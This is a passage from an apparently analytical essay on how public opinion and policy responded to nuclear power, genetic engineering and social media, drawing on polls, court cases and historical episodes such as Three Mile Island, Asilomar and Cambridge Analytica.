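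### Occupations at Wyhl and Seabrook

In Wyhl, a village in a wine-growing district on the German side of the Rhine, growers feared that vapor from a planned nuclear plant's cooling towers would block the sun and spoil the grapes. In February 1975 local people occupied the building site. Police cleared them out, but a few days later a crowd of more than 20,000 retook it. Protesters, including French activists, stayed for months, and after years in the courts the state government shelved the plant. The protest was the breakthrough for the West German antinuclear movement.

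American activists copied the tactic at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, where residents had narrowly voted against a plant at their 1976 town meeting and the utility had gone ahead with it. On May 1, 1977, police arrested 1,414 people on the site, and many refused bail and spent up to two weeks in National Guard armories. The occupation brought national coverage but did not stop the plant. The utility had also begun charging customers for the unfinished reactor, which did more political damage. In 1978 the state's pro-nuclear governor lost to a challenger who campaigned against the charge. One reactor opened in 1990, two years after the utility went bankrupt.

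### Why one accident mattered and others did not

Early on March 28, 1979, the cooling system failed in a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A valve opened to release pressure and stuck open. According to *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* in The New Atlantis, the operators mistook the loss of water for a leak they already knew about, and about two hours in, a partial meltdown was almost inevitable. Officials had not yet warned the public when, more than four hours after the accident began, a traffic reporter for a local pop station noticed volunteer firemen gathering near the plant and called in, according to *Nuclear Power in America* in The Wilson Quarterly.

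Nobody died in the Three Mile Island accident. The Los Angeles Times (1994) cites an independent review that found no convincing evidence of extra cancers nearby in the following six years. Yet the accident took up about 40% of American television's evening news in the first week.

Earlier accidents had caused at least as much harm but drawn far less notice. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, list leaks from the Windscale works in Britain, the contamination of a huge area of the Russian Urals and the partial meltdown of an American reactor. Secrecy explains why the Urals contamination drew little notice, but it explains much less about the American case, the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, whose fuel partly melted in October 1966. That accident became well known only after the 1975 book *We Almost Lost Detroit*. Newspapers marked the accident's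 fiftieth anniversary in 2016, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Media coverage of the commemoration of 50 years since the Fermi 1* (2016).

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani offer an explanation in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They studied television news, newsmagazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 on to identify frames, the ways of describing an issue that suggest what the problem is and who should solve it. For two decades one frame, progress, had almost no competition. A journalist in 1966 could report the Fermi 1 accident as a technical hitch on the way to cheap power, with hardly anyone to suggest otherwise. By 1979 several other frames were in circulation. In one, nuclear power was a runaway technology that its makers could no longer control. In another, public accountability, companies put profit before safety and regulators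 let them.

Both frames dominated coverage of Three Mile Island, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, which gives the example of a *Time* cover showing the reactor under the words "Nuclear Nightmare". The comparison with Fermi 1 is imperfect, though, because Three Mile Island would have made more news in any decade. It was a large commercial plant, the crisis lasted a week, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave.

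Twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident, cinemas began showing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown that a nuclear plant's owner tries to hide. Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media* describes how people unsure what to make of the accident used the film as a guide, as did reporters who knew little about nuclear power. The utility, Metropolitan Edison, then behaved rather like the company in the film. Its spokesmen said there was no risk of a meltdown, and federal regulators soon said there was. In polls taken afterwards, majorities accused the company of concealing the danger.

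The film's own effect on opinion is unknown. The nearest comparable Harris polls were taken in October 1978 and the week after the accident, so any change between them could come from the film or the accident.

### What the polls recorded

The standard source on American opinion is *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion*, a 1994 article by the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap. According to one summary of its figures, about 60% supported building more plants and 30% opposed it before the accident, and about 45% were on each side just after it. In the same summary, the share with no opinion falls from over 20% to under 10%. These numbers can't all come from a single question, since the figures from before the accident add up to more than 100%.

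The even split is well supported. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls taken in the nine months after the accident, reports that supporters' lead over opponents in the Harris series fell from 26 points to 1. The fall in "no opinion" is less certain. The "over 20%" figure may come from a different pollster, because the 1976 survey with 48% in favor and 31% against would leave 21% undecided. The share with no opinion also depends on the answers a poll offers. When CBS News and the *New York Times* let people say they hadn't made up their minds, about one in three did, even after the accident.

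Support rebounded unevenly. By August 1979 supporters' lead in the Harris poll had recovered to 19 points. Opponents twice came out ahead in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters led by 12 points. Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, describe three groups whose reactions would produce such a pattern. Some undecided people turn against nuclear power and stay opposed. Some supporters waver, then return if the accident does not affect them personally. Existing opponents only become more certain. On that account, an accident changes opinion lastingly mainly where many people had no view beforehand.

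The Resources review also reports that some opinions barely changed after the accident. A week later, 30% called nuclear plants "not so safe", only two points more than the previous October. In that October poll, 56% opposed a plant in their own community and 35% favored one, and a survey soon after the accident found virtually the same result. The accident did change whether people wanted the country to build more plants. Years of siting disputes may have already settled people's views on local plants, while the national question had remained fairly abstract for most of them.

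Poll respondents' policy demands were moderate. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but no more than 20% wanted to close all plants permanently. Changing how much assurance about safety a question included could shift measured opposition by 40 percentage points.

The longer trend is harder to pin down, partly because Rosa's accounts of it conflict. He writes in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 turned a vast majority against nuclear power. But according to IEEE Spectrum, his analysis of polls since 1975 showed that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, much of it in step with the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. The second account fits better with Hohenemser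 and Renn's figures, in which American opposition rose only six points from 43% after Chernobyl. If it is right, polls about power plants were partly measuring fear of war, which had also been mixed up with views of nuclear power in the 1950s.

Opinion kept shifting afterwards. Common Dreams (2016) reports a Gallup poll in which 54% of Americans opposed nuclear energy, the first majority against it since Gallup began asking in 1994. Opposition had been 43% a year earlier, and no accident had occurred in between. More recently, Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* has reported record support.

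### Did Three Mile Island stop nuclear building?

In *Nuclear Power*, Cohen and Lichter noted in 1983 that utilities had ordered no new reactors since the Three Mile Island accident and had cancelled many. They mainly blamed the growing influence of activists, worried citizens and the mass media over decisions that professionals used to make.

American reactor orders fell sharply before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and 13 in the next four years combined, with the last order in 1978. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The oil crisis of 1973 had made electricity more expensive, demand grew far more slowly than the utilities had planned for, and high interest rates made projects that took ten years to build especially expensive to finance. Utilities also cancelled coal plants in the same period, which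 fear of radiation cannot explain.

Building did not stop in 1979 either. The United States had about 70 working reactors that year and 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many of those they had begun. They abandoned others at great cost. The cover of a 1984 report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) showed a reactor in Washington state that its owners had put off indefinitely at 60% complete, after spending $2.1 billion.

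After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators paused licensing and required expensive changes to plants under construction, and each delay added to the interest costs. This probably helped to end some projects that were already in trouble, and it gave utilities another reason not to order new plants when interest rates fell. Earlier disputes also contributed, because the procedures that followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling took time. It is still disputed how much of the decline was due to opposition and how much to money, partly because opponents deliberately made plants more expensive.

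### Similar worry, different policy

Austria rejected nuclear power before any famous reactor accident. It had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and in November 1978 the government asked voters whether to switch it on. They voted no by 50.5% to 49.5%, parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant never ran.

Within a few months, nearly everyone in the rich countries had heard of the Three Mile Island accident, but its effect on opposition to nuclear power varied by country. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* found large increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden and little change in Japan or West Germany. In France, 76% called the accident serious or catastrophic, yet opposition, if anything, continued to fall.

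Koopmans and Duyvendak compared eight countries over a longer period. Net opposition in the table is the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990. The last column gives the average radiation dose per person, in millisieverts, that the US Department of Energy expected from Chernobyl over 50 years. The data in that column come from Hohenemser and Renn.

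| Country | Nuclear share of electricity in 1988, as % of the 1974 plan | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 | Chernobyl dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 132 | 12 | 6 | 0.09 |
| France | 103 | 2 | −3 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland | 84 | −2 | 10 | 0.72 |
| West Germany | 72 | 11 | 19 | 0.95 |
| United Kingdom | 44 | −32 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Netherlands | 11 | 26 | 27 | 0.23 |
| Denmark | 0 | −3 | 49 | 0.16 |
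| Italy | 0 | −24 | 46 | 0.91 |

In 1978 the French were slightly more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes and much more hostile than the Italians. France built every plant it had planned, while Denmark built none and Italy closed the ones it had. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion mostly followed policy. They argue that where opponents managed to block plants, the public took this as proof that something was wrong with the plants, and where nothing could stop the program, people came to see it as unavoidable. Chernobyl may explain part of the change in Italian opinion, since Italy was fairly heavily exposed to the fallout, but Denmark received little fallout and opinion there moved almost as far.

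French opponents had few places to take a complaint. A state-owned utility built the plants, and the ministries behind it did not have to win over regional governments. The Socialists had supported the movement while they were in opposition, but continued the program almost unchanged after they took office in 1981. In West Germany the states had a say in licensing, courts could halt construction for years, and the Social Democrats were turning against nuclear power by the mid-1980s.

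The difference was clearest after Chernobyl. On the German side of a Rhine bridge at Kehl, officials kept children off the grass and lettuces stayed in the ground. On the French side, around Strasbourg, officials declared very similar lettuces harmless. Protest surged in West Germany, but there was hardly any in France. According to Hohenemser and Renn, 63% of the French thought their government was not telling the truth. They had no major party to take up their distrust. The German movement was already campaigning against a used-fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, and had brought out 80,000 people there less than a month before the accident. In the Netherlands, the government quickly postponed a decision on two new reactors, and the few rallies drew a few dozen people each.

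Koopmans and Duyvendak take this as evidence that the same event can produce a major grievance in one country and none in another. Their argument assumes that the countries suffered about equally, but the table gives reason to doubt that, since the average German dose was about four times the French one. Hohenemser and Renn found that opposition rose more in countries with higher doses, with a correlation of 0.82. The two findings can both be right if radiation, or news of it, changed what people told pollsters, while parties, courts and existing campaigns determined whether they protested. Switzerland received three quarters of the German dose and had a few large demonstrations, which ended after the government postponed its most controversial plant.

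Other researchers doubt that political openings explain so much. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, Rucht compared the United States, France and West Germany and judged the idea too simple to account for the variety of movements and tactics. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb examined 18 rich countries before Chernobyl and found that public opinion helped determine policy, along with divisions among the elite, political institutions and how achievable the movement's goals were. Policy may well shape public opinion too. Austrians were almost evenly divided when they voted in 1978, but over the following decades they became one of the most firmly anti-nuclear publics in Europe, even though they had no working reactor of their own.

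## Historical case: genetic engineering

The scientists who invented genetic engineering raised the alarm about it themselves, whereas residents, environmentalists and lawyers led the early fights over nuclear plants. In the early 1970s these scientists learned to join DNA, the molecule that carries genes, from different organisms. The technique drew political attention twice. In the 1970s people feared that a dangerous microbe would escape from a laboratory, but the fear faded within a few years. In the 1990s people objected to genetically modified food, and their opposition kept most modified crops out of Europe's fields.

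### Scientists call a halt

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium got out, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1974 other researchers had found easier ways to combine DNA, and Berg brought together a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That July the group published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off from giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and from putting DNA from animal viruses into them. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,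 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met lawyers and journalists at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to settle how the work could resume. They agreed that most of it could, if the precautions matched each experiment's estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. Researchers had to work in laboratories built to contain organisms, with the strictest rating, P4, for the most dangerous work. They also had to use weakened strains of *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). The guidelines bound only people with federal money, so companies could ignore them.

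The scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had barely covered the subject now ran scare headlines, and two months later Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing.

### The Cambridge hearings

On June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, questioned Harvard scientists about a laboratory the university wanted to renovate for genetic work. Some of Harvard's own biologists had objected to it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, loathed Harvard, according to Cambridge Day, and warned of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". A transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the scientists to spell out their abbreviations because most people in the room were laypeople. Vellucci had somebody to blame even though nobody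 in Cambridge had been hurt.

After a second crowded hearing in July, the council asked for a pause in the riskier work and appointed a review board of eight residents, among them a nurse, a physician and a former councillor. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Vellucci wanted to extend the pause by 90 days and got 30, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. In February he joined the rest of the council in voting for an ordinance based on the board's advice, which included a seat for laboratory technicians on safety committees.

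The board's members had no stake in the research and still came to accept it, but eight people who spent months on the question are a poor guide to what the wider public thought. People in the city still remember the dispute, and in June 2026 a theater company restaged the hearing at City Hall (GBH, *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026).

### Why Congress passed nothing

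By early 1977 a federal law looked almost certain, but no bill became law. On March 17 the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977) took testimony on three bills, and Kennedy was preparing a stricter one in the Senate.

Distillations reports that when Berg was asked in March 1977 whether he would call for the pause again, he said he didn't know. By April he, Roy Curtiss and other originators of the guidelines thought they had vastly overstated the danger, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation. Curtiss wrote to the NIH director with evidence for looser rules, and in June, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. The historian Susan Wright later argued that commercial and political pressure did more than new data to end the debate. Experiments did show that the standard laboratory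 strain of *E. coli* was very hard to turn into a dangerous one, but companies and universities also had much to gain from the work.

The bills were also weak because nearly everyone accepted the NIH guidelines as the safety standard, which left legislators fighting over administrative detail and over whether towns like Cambridge could set stricter rules. Kennedy gave up his bill in the autumn of 1977, the NIH began loosening its guidelines the following year, and bacteria were soon making human insulin for diabetics.

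Public attention faded because the experts who had raised the alarm withdrew it, and there was no injured person to keep raising it. In Downs's cycle, by contrast, attention fades as people recognize the cost of a solution. The NIH committee that reviewed the research lasted four decades longer than the public's interest, as Downs would have predicted.

### From the dairy to the supermarket

In November 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a growth hormone for dairy cows that Monsanto, an American chemical and seed company, made with modified bacteria. The hormone raised a cow's milk yield by roughly a tenth. Small dairy farmers feared that the extra milk would push down prices. Consumer groups feared that treated cows would get more udder infections and that the antibiotics used to treat them would end up in the milk. A White House report in 1994 found no evidence of a threat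 to people or animals, but British scientists accused Monsanto of blocking publication of their evidence on udder infections for three years, according to the campaign group Third World Network. Canada refused the hormone in 1999 and the European Union banned it, both citing animal health.

Whole foods followed in May 1994, when the California company Calgene began selling a modified tomato three days after the FDA cleared it, with a label on each tomato and bright red brochures, according to Invention & Technology's *The Growth Of Genetically Modified Foods*. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from another modified tomato. The purée was clearly labeled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans in three years.

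On March 20, 1996, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had told the public for years that beef was safe. Two weeks later the European Commission approved imports of a Monsanto soybean genetically modified to survive the company's weedkiller. The first American shipments arrived that autumn with modified and ordinary beans mixed together. European retailers had asked exporters to keep them apart, but the exporters had refused, saying the beans were equivalent and separation was too expensive. Shoppers could not easily avoid the modified soy, because soy is in a large share of processed foods and the modified kind was not labeled. They could now object that they had been denied a choice, however safe the beans were.

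In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. British headlines went from "The World's first" to "Hitler's dream" within a day, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000). George Gaskell, a social psychologist in London, helped lead the main European surveys of public attitudes to biotechnology.

The British press turned against genetically modified food in 1998 and early 1999. Arpad Pusztai, a researcher in Aberdeen, said on television that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. His institute suspended him, some scientists defended him, and several national newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein food". The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged his experiments flawed.

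Supermarkets acted at about the same time. A small chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that its products would contain no modified ingredients, and larger chains followed. Gaskell thought they did so less for safety than to protect their competitive position. The withdrawals were a response to public alarm, but they also added to it. People in Gaskell's focus groups took them as proof that they had been right to worry. One summary of their reaction was, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

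### A halt in Europe and a recall in America

The EU approved its last genetically modified crop of the decade in October 1998. In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would block further approvals until there were stricter rules on labeling and tracing. No law ordered the halt, so writers date its start differently. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* puts it in 1999. The halt ended in May 2004, after the new rules were in force, when the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn.

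Meanwhile, American farmers had planted modified seed on over half of their soybean acreage, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight*, and world plantings of modified crops had grown from 4 million acres in 1996 to more than 100 million in 2000. European opposition still affected American farmers. In 2004 Monsanto dropped a modified wheat because many farmers in the United States and Canada feared they could not sell it in Europe or Japan, according to the Financial Times' *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004).

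In September 2000, American campaigners had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a maize that made its own insecticide. Regulators had approved it only as animal feed because they could not rule out that the insecticidal protein might cause allergies in people. The manufacturer recalled the shells within days, and other companies recalled about 300 more products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested the blood of 17 people who had reported reactions and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. Farmers whose maize had lost value later won a $110 million settlement. The incident had most of the features of a focusing event, and an organized group had a demand ready, but Congress passed no new safety law. Regulators stopped approving crops for feed alone, which fixed the fault campaigners had exposed.

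About nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted genetically modified food labeled, but few raised the subject unprompted. The FDA had decided in 1992 that such food needed no special label. Californian voters rejected mandatory labels in 2012 by 51% to 49%, after food and seed companies spent some $45 million against the measure. Washington state voters did the same in 2013, and Oregon voters did in 2014 by fewer than a thousand votes. Vermont's legislature passed a labeling law that took effect in July 2016. Food companies that had fought every state measure now wanted one national rule. Within weeks, Congress overrode Vermont's law with a weaker one, which lets companies put the information behind a code that shoppers must scan with a phone.

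### What the Eurobarometer surveys found

In 1999, interviewers for the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked 16,082 people, about a thousand in each member state, whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell found that most people who answered consistently fell into three patterns. Supporters thought a use good on every count, risk-tolerant supporters saw a risk but accepted it, and opponents thought it bad on every count. Among people who fit one of these patterns, the share opposed to modified food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

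That majority is only among people who fit one of the three patterns, and they were fewer than half of those surveyed in 1999. As a share of everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while the two kinds of supporter together fell from 32% to 21%. Many Europeans had stopped being in favor without becoming firm opponents. Genetic tests and medicines made with modified bacteria stayed popular, so Europeans had not turned against biotechnology in general.

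The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), based on 30,800 interviews in 32 countries, tracks a simpler question: whether genetically modified food should be encouraged. The table gives the percentage who agreed, among people with an opinion.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 |
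| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

British support fell by 15 points during the press campaign and had recovered more than half of that loss by 2002. In Germany and the Netherlands, support fell most steeply between 2002 and 2005, long after the British press campaign. In 2010, 23% of EU citizens were in favor and 61% were against, with people without an opinion included in the total.

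### Did the public misjudge the risk or see no benefit?

Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argued in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that many people saw no point in genetically modified foods. The first modified crops saved farmers work or pesticide, and in focus groups in ten countries people asked why anyone would change food that was plentiful and already good. Regulators and companies mostly assumed instead that people overestimated the danger and needed better information.

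To test this, they sorted 4,524 respondents from the 1999 survey by whether they expected benefits from modified food and whether they saw risks to future generations.

| View of modified food | Share of people | Share of that group who would encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Benefits and risk | 18% | 52% |
| No benefits and no risk | 6% | 27% |
| No benefits and risk | 62% | 17% |

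People who saw benefits despite a risk were about twice as likely to favor modified food as people who saw neither. Seeing no risk therefore did little to raise support among people who expected no benefit. Beliefs about risk also affected support more than twice as strongly among people who were sure of the benefits as among people who saw none. Gaskell and colleagues compared this with mobile phones, which people kept buying despite reports about brain damage because phones were useful. In the same survey, 69% of Americans and 46% of Europeans called modified food useful.

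A single survey cannot show which belief came first. Someone who dislikes the whole idea may deny its benefits for that reason, as the paper acknowledges. The 2010 survey also supports the opposite conclusion, since perceived safety was by far the best predictor of support.

The same survey described two apples that would need less pesticide, one with a gene from a bacterium or an animal and the other with a gene from a wild apple. The first got 33% support, only slightly more than the 27% for modified food in general, even though its benefit was clear. The second got 55%. Keeping the gene within the species therefore raised support more than the benefit did, although differences in wording make the comparison loose. On this evidence, many Europeans objected to some of the science as well as to pointless products, but not to all of the science. In 1998 Swiss voters rejected by two to one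 wide limits on genetic engineering, which the drug industry had called a threat to medical research, but in 2005 they approved a five-year ban on growing modified crops.

### Why Europe and the United States diverged

The most popular explanation for European resistance is that regulators had just been wrong about beef during the mad cow crisis, so people did not believe them about genetically modified soy. Some research links trust to acceptance. In the 1999 survey, people who had more trust in government, industry and shops were more likely to expect benefits without risk. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* treats the dispute as part of a wider change in how Europeans handled risk, and The Wilson Quarterly attributes much of the resistance to lost confidence in science.

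However, the timing and geography of the opposition don't fit this explanation well. In the autumn of 1996, more than six months after the announcement about beef, most British people with an opinion still wanted to encourage modified food. Support was lowest in Austria, which had found no cases of the cattle disease. In 1999 the proportion of opponents in Britain, the center of the epidemic, was the same as in Europe as a whole, while in Greece it was 81%. More recently, *Japanese Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Food* found people in France and Japan more resistant to several modified crops than people in Britain and the United States. Mad cow disease probably made journalists and shoppers more willing to listen to critics, but it can't have been the main cause of opposition across the continent.

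Retailers explain more of what happened in shops. In countries such as Britain, a few large chains dominated the grocery trade and sold much of their food under their own names, so one complaint could damage a whole store's reputation. A chain could also gain customers by promising to leave out modified soy. American companies had little reason to make that promise while few shoppers knew what they were eating. When the choice was visible, many Americans acted much as Europeans did. American dairies could label milk as coming from cows not treated with genetically engineered growth hormone, and enough shoppers preferred it that Walmart, the largest American grocer, stopped using milk from treated cows for its own brand in 2008.

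In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro drew on interviews and documents to follow activists and biotechnology companies over several decades. They argue that activists succeeded where the industry had a weak point, which in Europe was the retailer. Monsanto sold seed to farmers and could ignore shoppers, but supermarkets could not. This explains why similar campaigns did better in Europe than in the United States. It is harder to say how much the campaigning added, since activists also chose to work where the public was already sympathetic. Support in Greece fell by 28 points between 1996 and 1999, during an intensive national campaign, yet Danish support did not change.

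Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, gives most weight to political tradition. Her *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares Britain, Germany and the United States over about three decades and argues that each has its own settled way of testing expert claims, which she calls a civic epistemology. Americans fight over evidence in court and in public, the British look to experienced people of good standing, and Germans want expert panels that represent all the relevant bodies. The laws also differed. American regulators decided in 1986 to judge products under existing laws, regardless of how they were made. A 1990 European directive made genetic modification itself the reason for special approval and gave national governments a vote. European opponents could therefore lobby more than a dozen governments after American regulators had already let the crops through. In April 1997 more than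 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition for a ban, and their government was one of several that kept approved crops out.

Three countries are too few to separate the effect of tradition from that of their other differences, and tradition changes too slowly to explain why opinion fell so fast in the late 1990s. Differences in law are better evidence, because the law determined what a complaint could achieve. But they don't explain why Spanish farmers grew modified maize under the same directive that Austria's government used against it. The European Commission noted that support was generally higher where farmers grew the crops and lower where governments had banned them. Public support could have been a cause or a result of these differences, as with nuclear power.

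### Concern without attention

By 2019 only 27% of Europeans chose genetically modified ingredients as a food worry, placing them eighth on a list of 15. The campaign site GMWatch disputes the conclusion that people no longer mind. In Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), 9% of 26,370 people named new biotechnology, such as genome editing, among the topics that concerned them most, from a list of 15. But they could choose only topics they had heard of, and 37% had heard of this one. Both questions measured how prominent the issue was among people's food concerns, so neither shows how many people would still object to modified food if it reached their shops.

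In June 2026 the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced new rules for plants altered with recent techniques. Regulators will treat a plant as ordinary if its changes are limited and breeders could have made them by conventional means, which moves the EU closer to the American approach of judging the product rather than how it was made. Plants that tolerate weedkiller, as Monsanto's soybean did, cannot qualify, an exception that members of the Parliament insisted on.

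## Historical case: social media

Facebook's first critics used the site every day and meant to go on using it, whereas shoppers who disliked modified soy wanted it off the shelves. Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook at Harvard in 2004, and it spread through American colleges before opening to the general public in 2006. The company, which also owns Instagram, renamed itself Meta in 2021. People chose to join, it was free, and it had few of the features Slovic found in dreaded hazards. The early complaints were about privacy. Twenty years later, jurors in Los Angeles had to decide whether the design of Instagram and YouTube had made one young woman ill.

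### Users complain, and parents blame other people

In September 2006 Facebook introduced News Feed, which gathered friends' new photos, breakups and other changes into one running list. Users could already see these changes, but only by visiting each friend's page. Within days more than 700,000 people, out of fewer than ten million users, joined a protest group on Facebook. Zuckerberg apologized and added privacy settings but kept News Feed.

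A year later the company launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. One man's wife learned from Beacon that he had bought her a ring for Christmas. He became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that Facebook settled for $9.5 million, and the company closed Beacon. His complaint was a full grievance, but few users went that far. In May 2010, when Facebook had more than 400 million users, about 30,000 pledged to leave on "Quit Facebook Day". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy. In 2011 the company agreed to 20 years of outside audits, but Congress passed no law.

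Worry about children developed separately. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media. But when a child came to harm, adults usually blamed another person. Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself in October 2006 after receiving cruel messages on MySpace, then the leading social network, from a boy whom a neighbor had helped to invent. Federal prosecutors charged the neighbor with breaking MySpace's terms of use, which made the company the victim in the case. A judge threw out the neighbor's conviction in 2009.

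A Texas mother sued MySpace in 2006 after a man assaulted her teenage daughter, who had met him on the site. The courts dismissed the case under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Anyone who wanted to hold a social network responsible for a child's injury needed a different argument about what the company had done wrong.

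### The 2016 election and Cambridge Analytica

After Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2016, many of his opponents blamed false stories on Facebook. Zuckerberg called that "a pretty crazy idea". The following autumn the company disclosed that a Russian organization had posed as Americans, and that its posts might have reached 126 million people. The effect on votes was probably small. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,500 American Twitter users they had surveyed during the campaign, and found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. They detected no link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

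The next scandal involved a British consulting firm, Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz app on Facebook, and the app also collected data about their friends, which brought the total to about 87 million profiles. The firm used the data to aim political advertising, and Trump's 2016 campaign was among its clients. *The Guardian* had reported the main facts in December 2015, when the client was Senator Ted Cruz, but few people noticed. On March 17, 2018, its sister paper *The Observer* and the *New York Times* published a fuller story with the help of a former employee, Christopher Wylie. Zuckerberg testified before Congress for two days in April.

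The difference resembles that between the Fermi 1 and Three Mile Island accidents. In 2015 the story was about one candidate's unusual data supplier, but by 2018 readers already thought of Facebook as a company that let outsiders manipulate elections. The 2018 reports also had an insider and many more documents, so readers' view of Facebook doesn't fully explain the difference. Britain's data regulator later concluded that the firm had mostly used common methods, and that the firm's own staff had doubted some of its claims. People blamed Facebook both for losing control of their data, which had happened, and for swinging an election, for which the evidence was weak.

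The FTC fined Meta $5 billion in 2019. New Mexico took its own case to trial, and in September 2026 jurors found more than 43 million violations of state consumer law, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The count is so high because the jurors accepted that a misleading statement about privacy or content moderation had deceived all 2.1 million residents, whether or not they used Facebook. A judge then set a penalty of $25 billion, about $580 per violation. Meta's lawyers objected that the jury had not found that anyone in New Mexico had heard the statements or been harmed by them, and the company plans to appeal.

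### How opinion turned

Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether technology companies have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. The share who said positive fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, while the share who said negative rose from 17% to 33%. Views worsened in both parties, but more among Republicans. The table lists Pew's figures alongside official actions.

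| Year | What Americans told Pew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Technology companies: 71% positive, 17% negative | |
| 2018 | | California passed a privacy law |
| 2019 | Technology companies: 50% positive, 33% negative | The FTC fined Facebook |
| 2020 | Social media: 10% mostly positive, 64% mostly negative | |
| 2022 | 32% of teenagers said social media was mostly bad for people their age | California passed design rules for sites children use |
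| 2023 | | Britain passed its Online Safety Act, and dozens of American states sued Meta |
| 2024 | | Australia passed a minimum age of 16 |
| 2025 | 48% of teenagers said social media was mostly bad for people their age | Australia's minimum age took effect |

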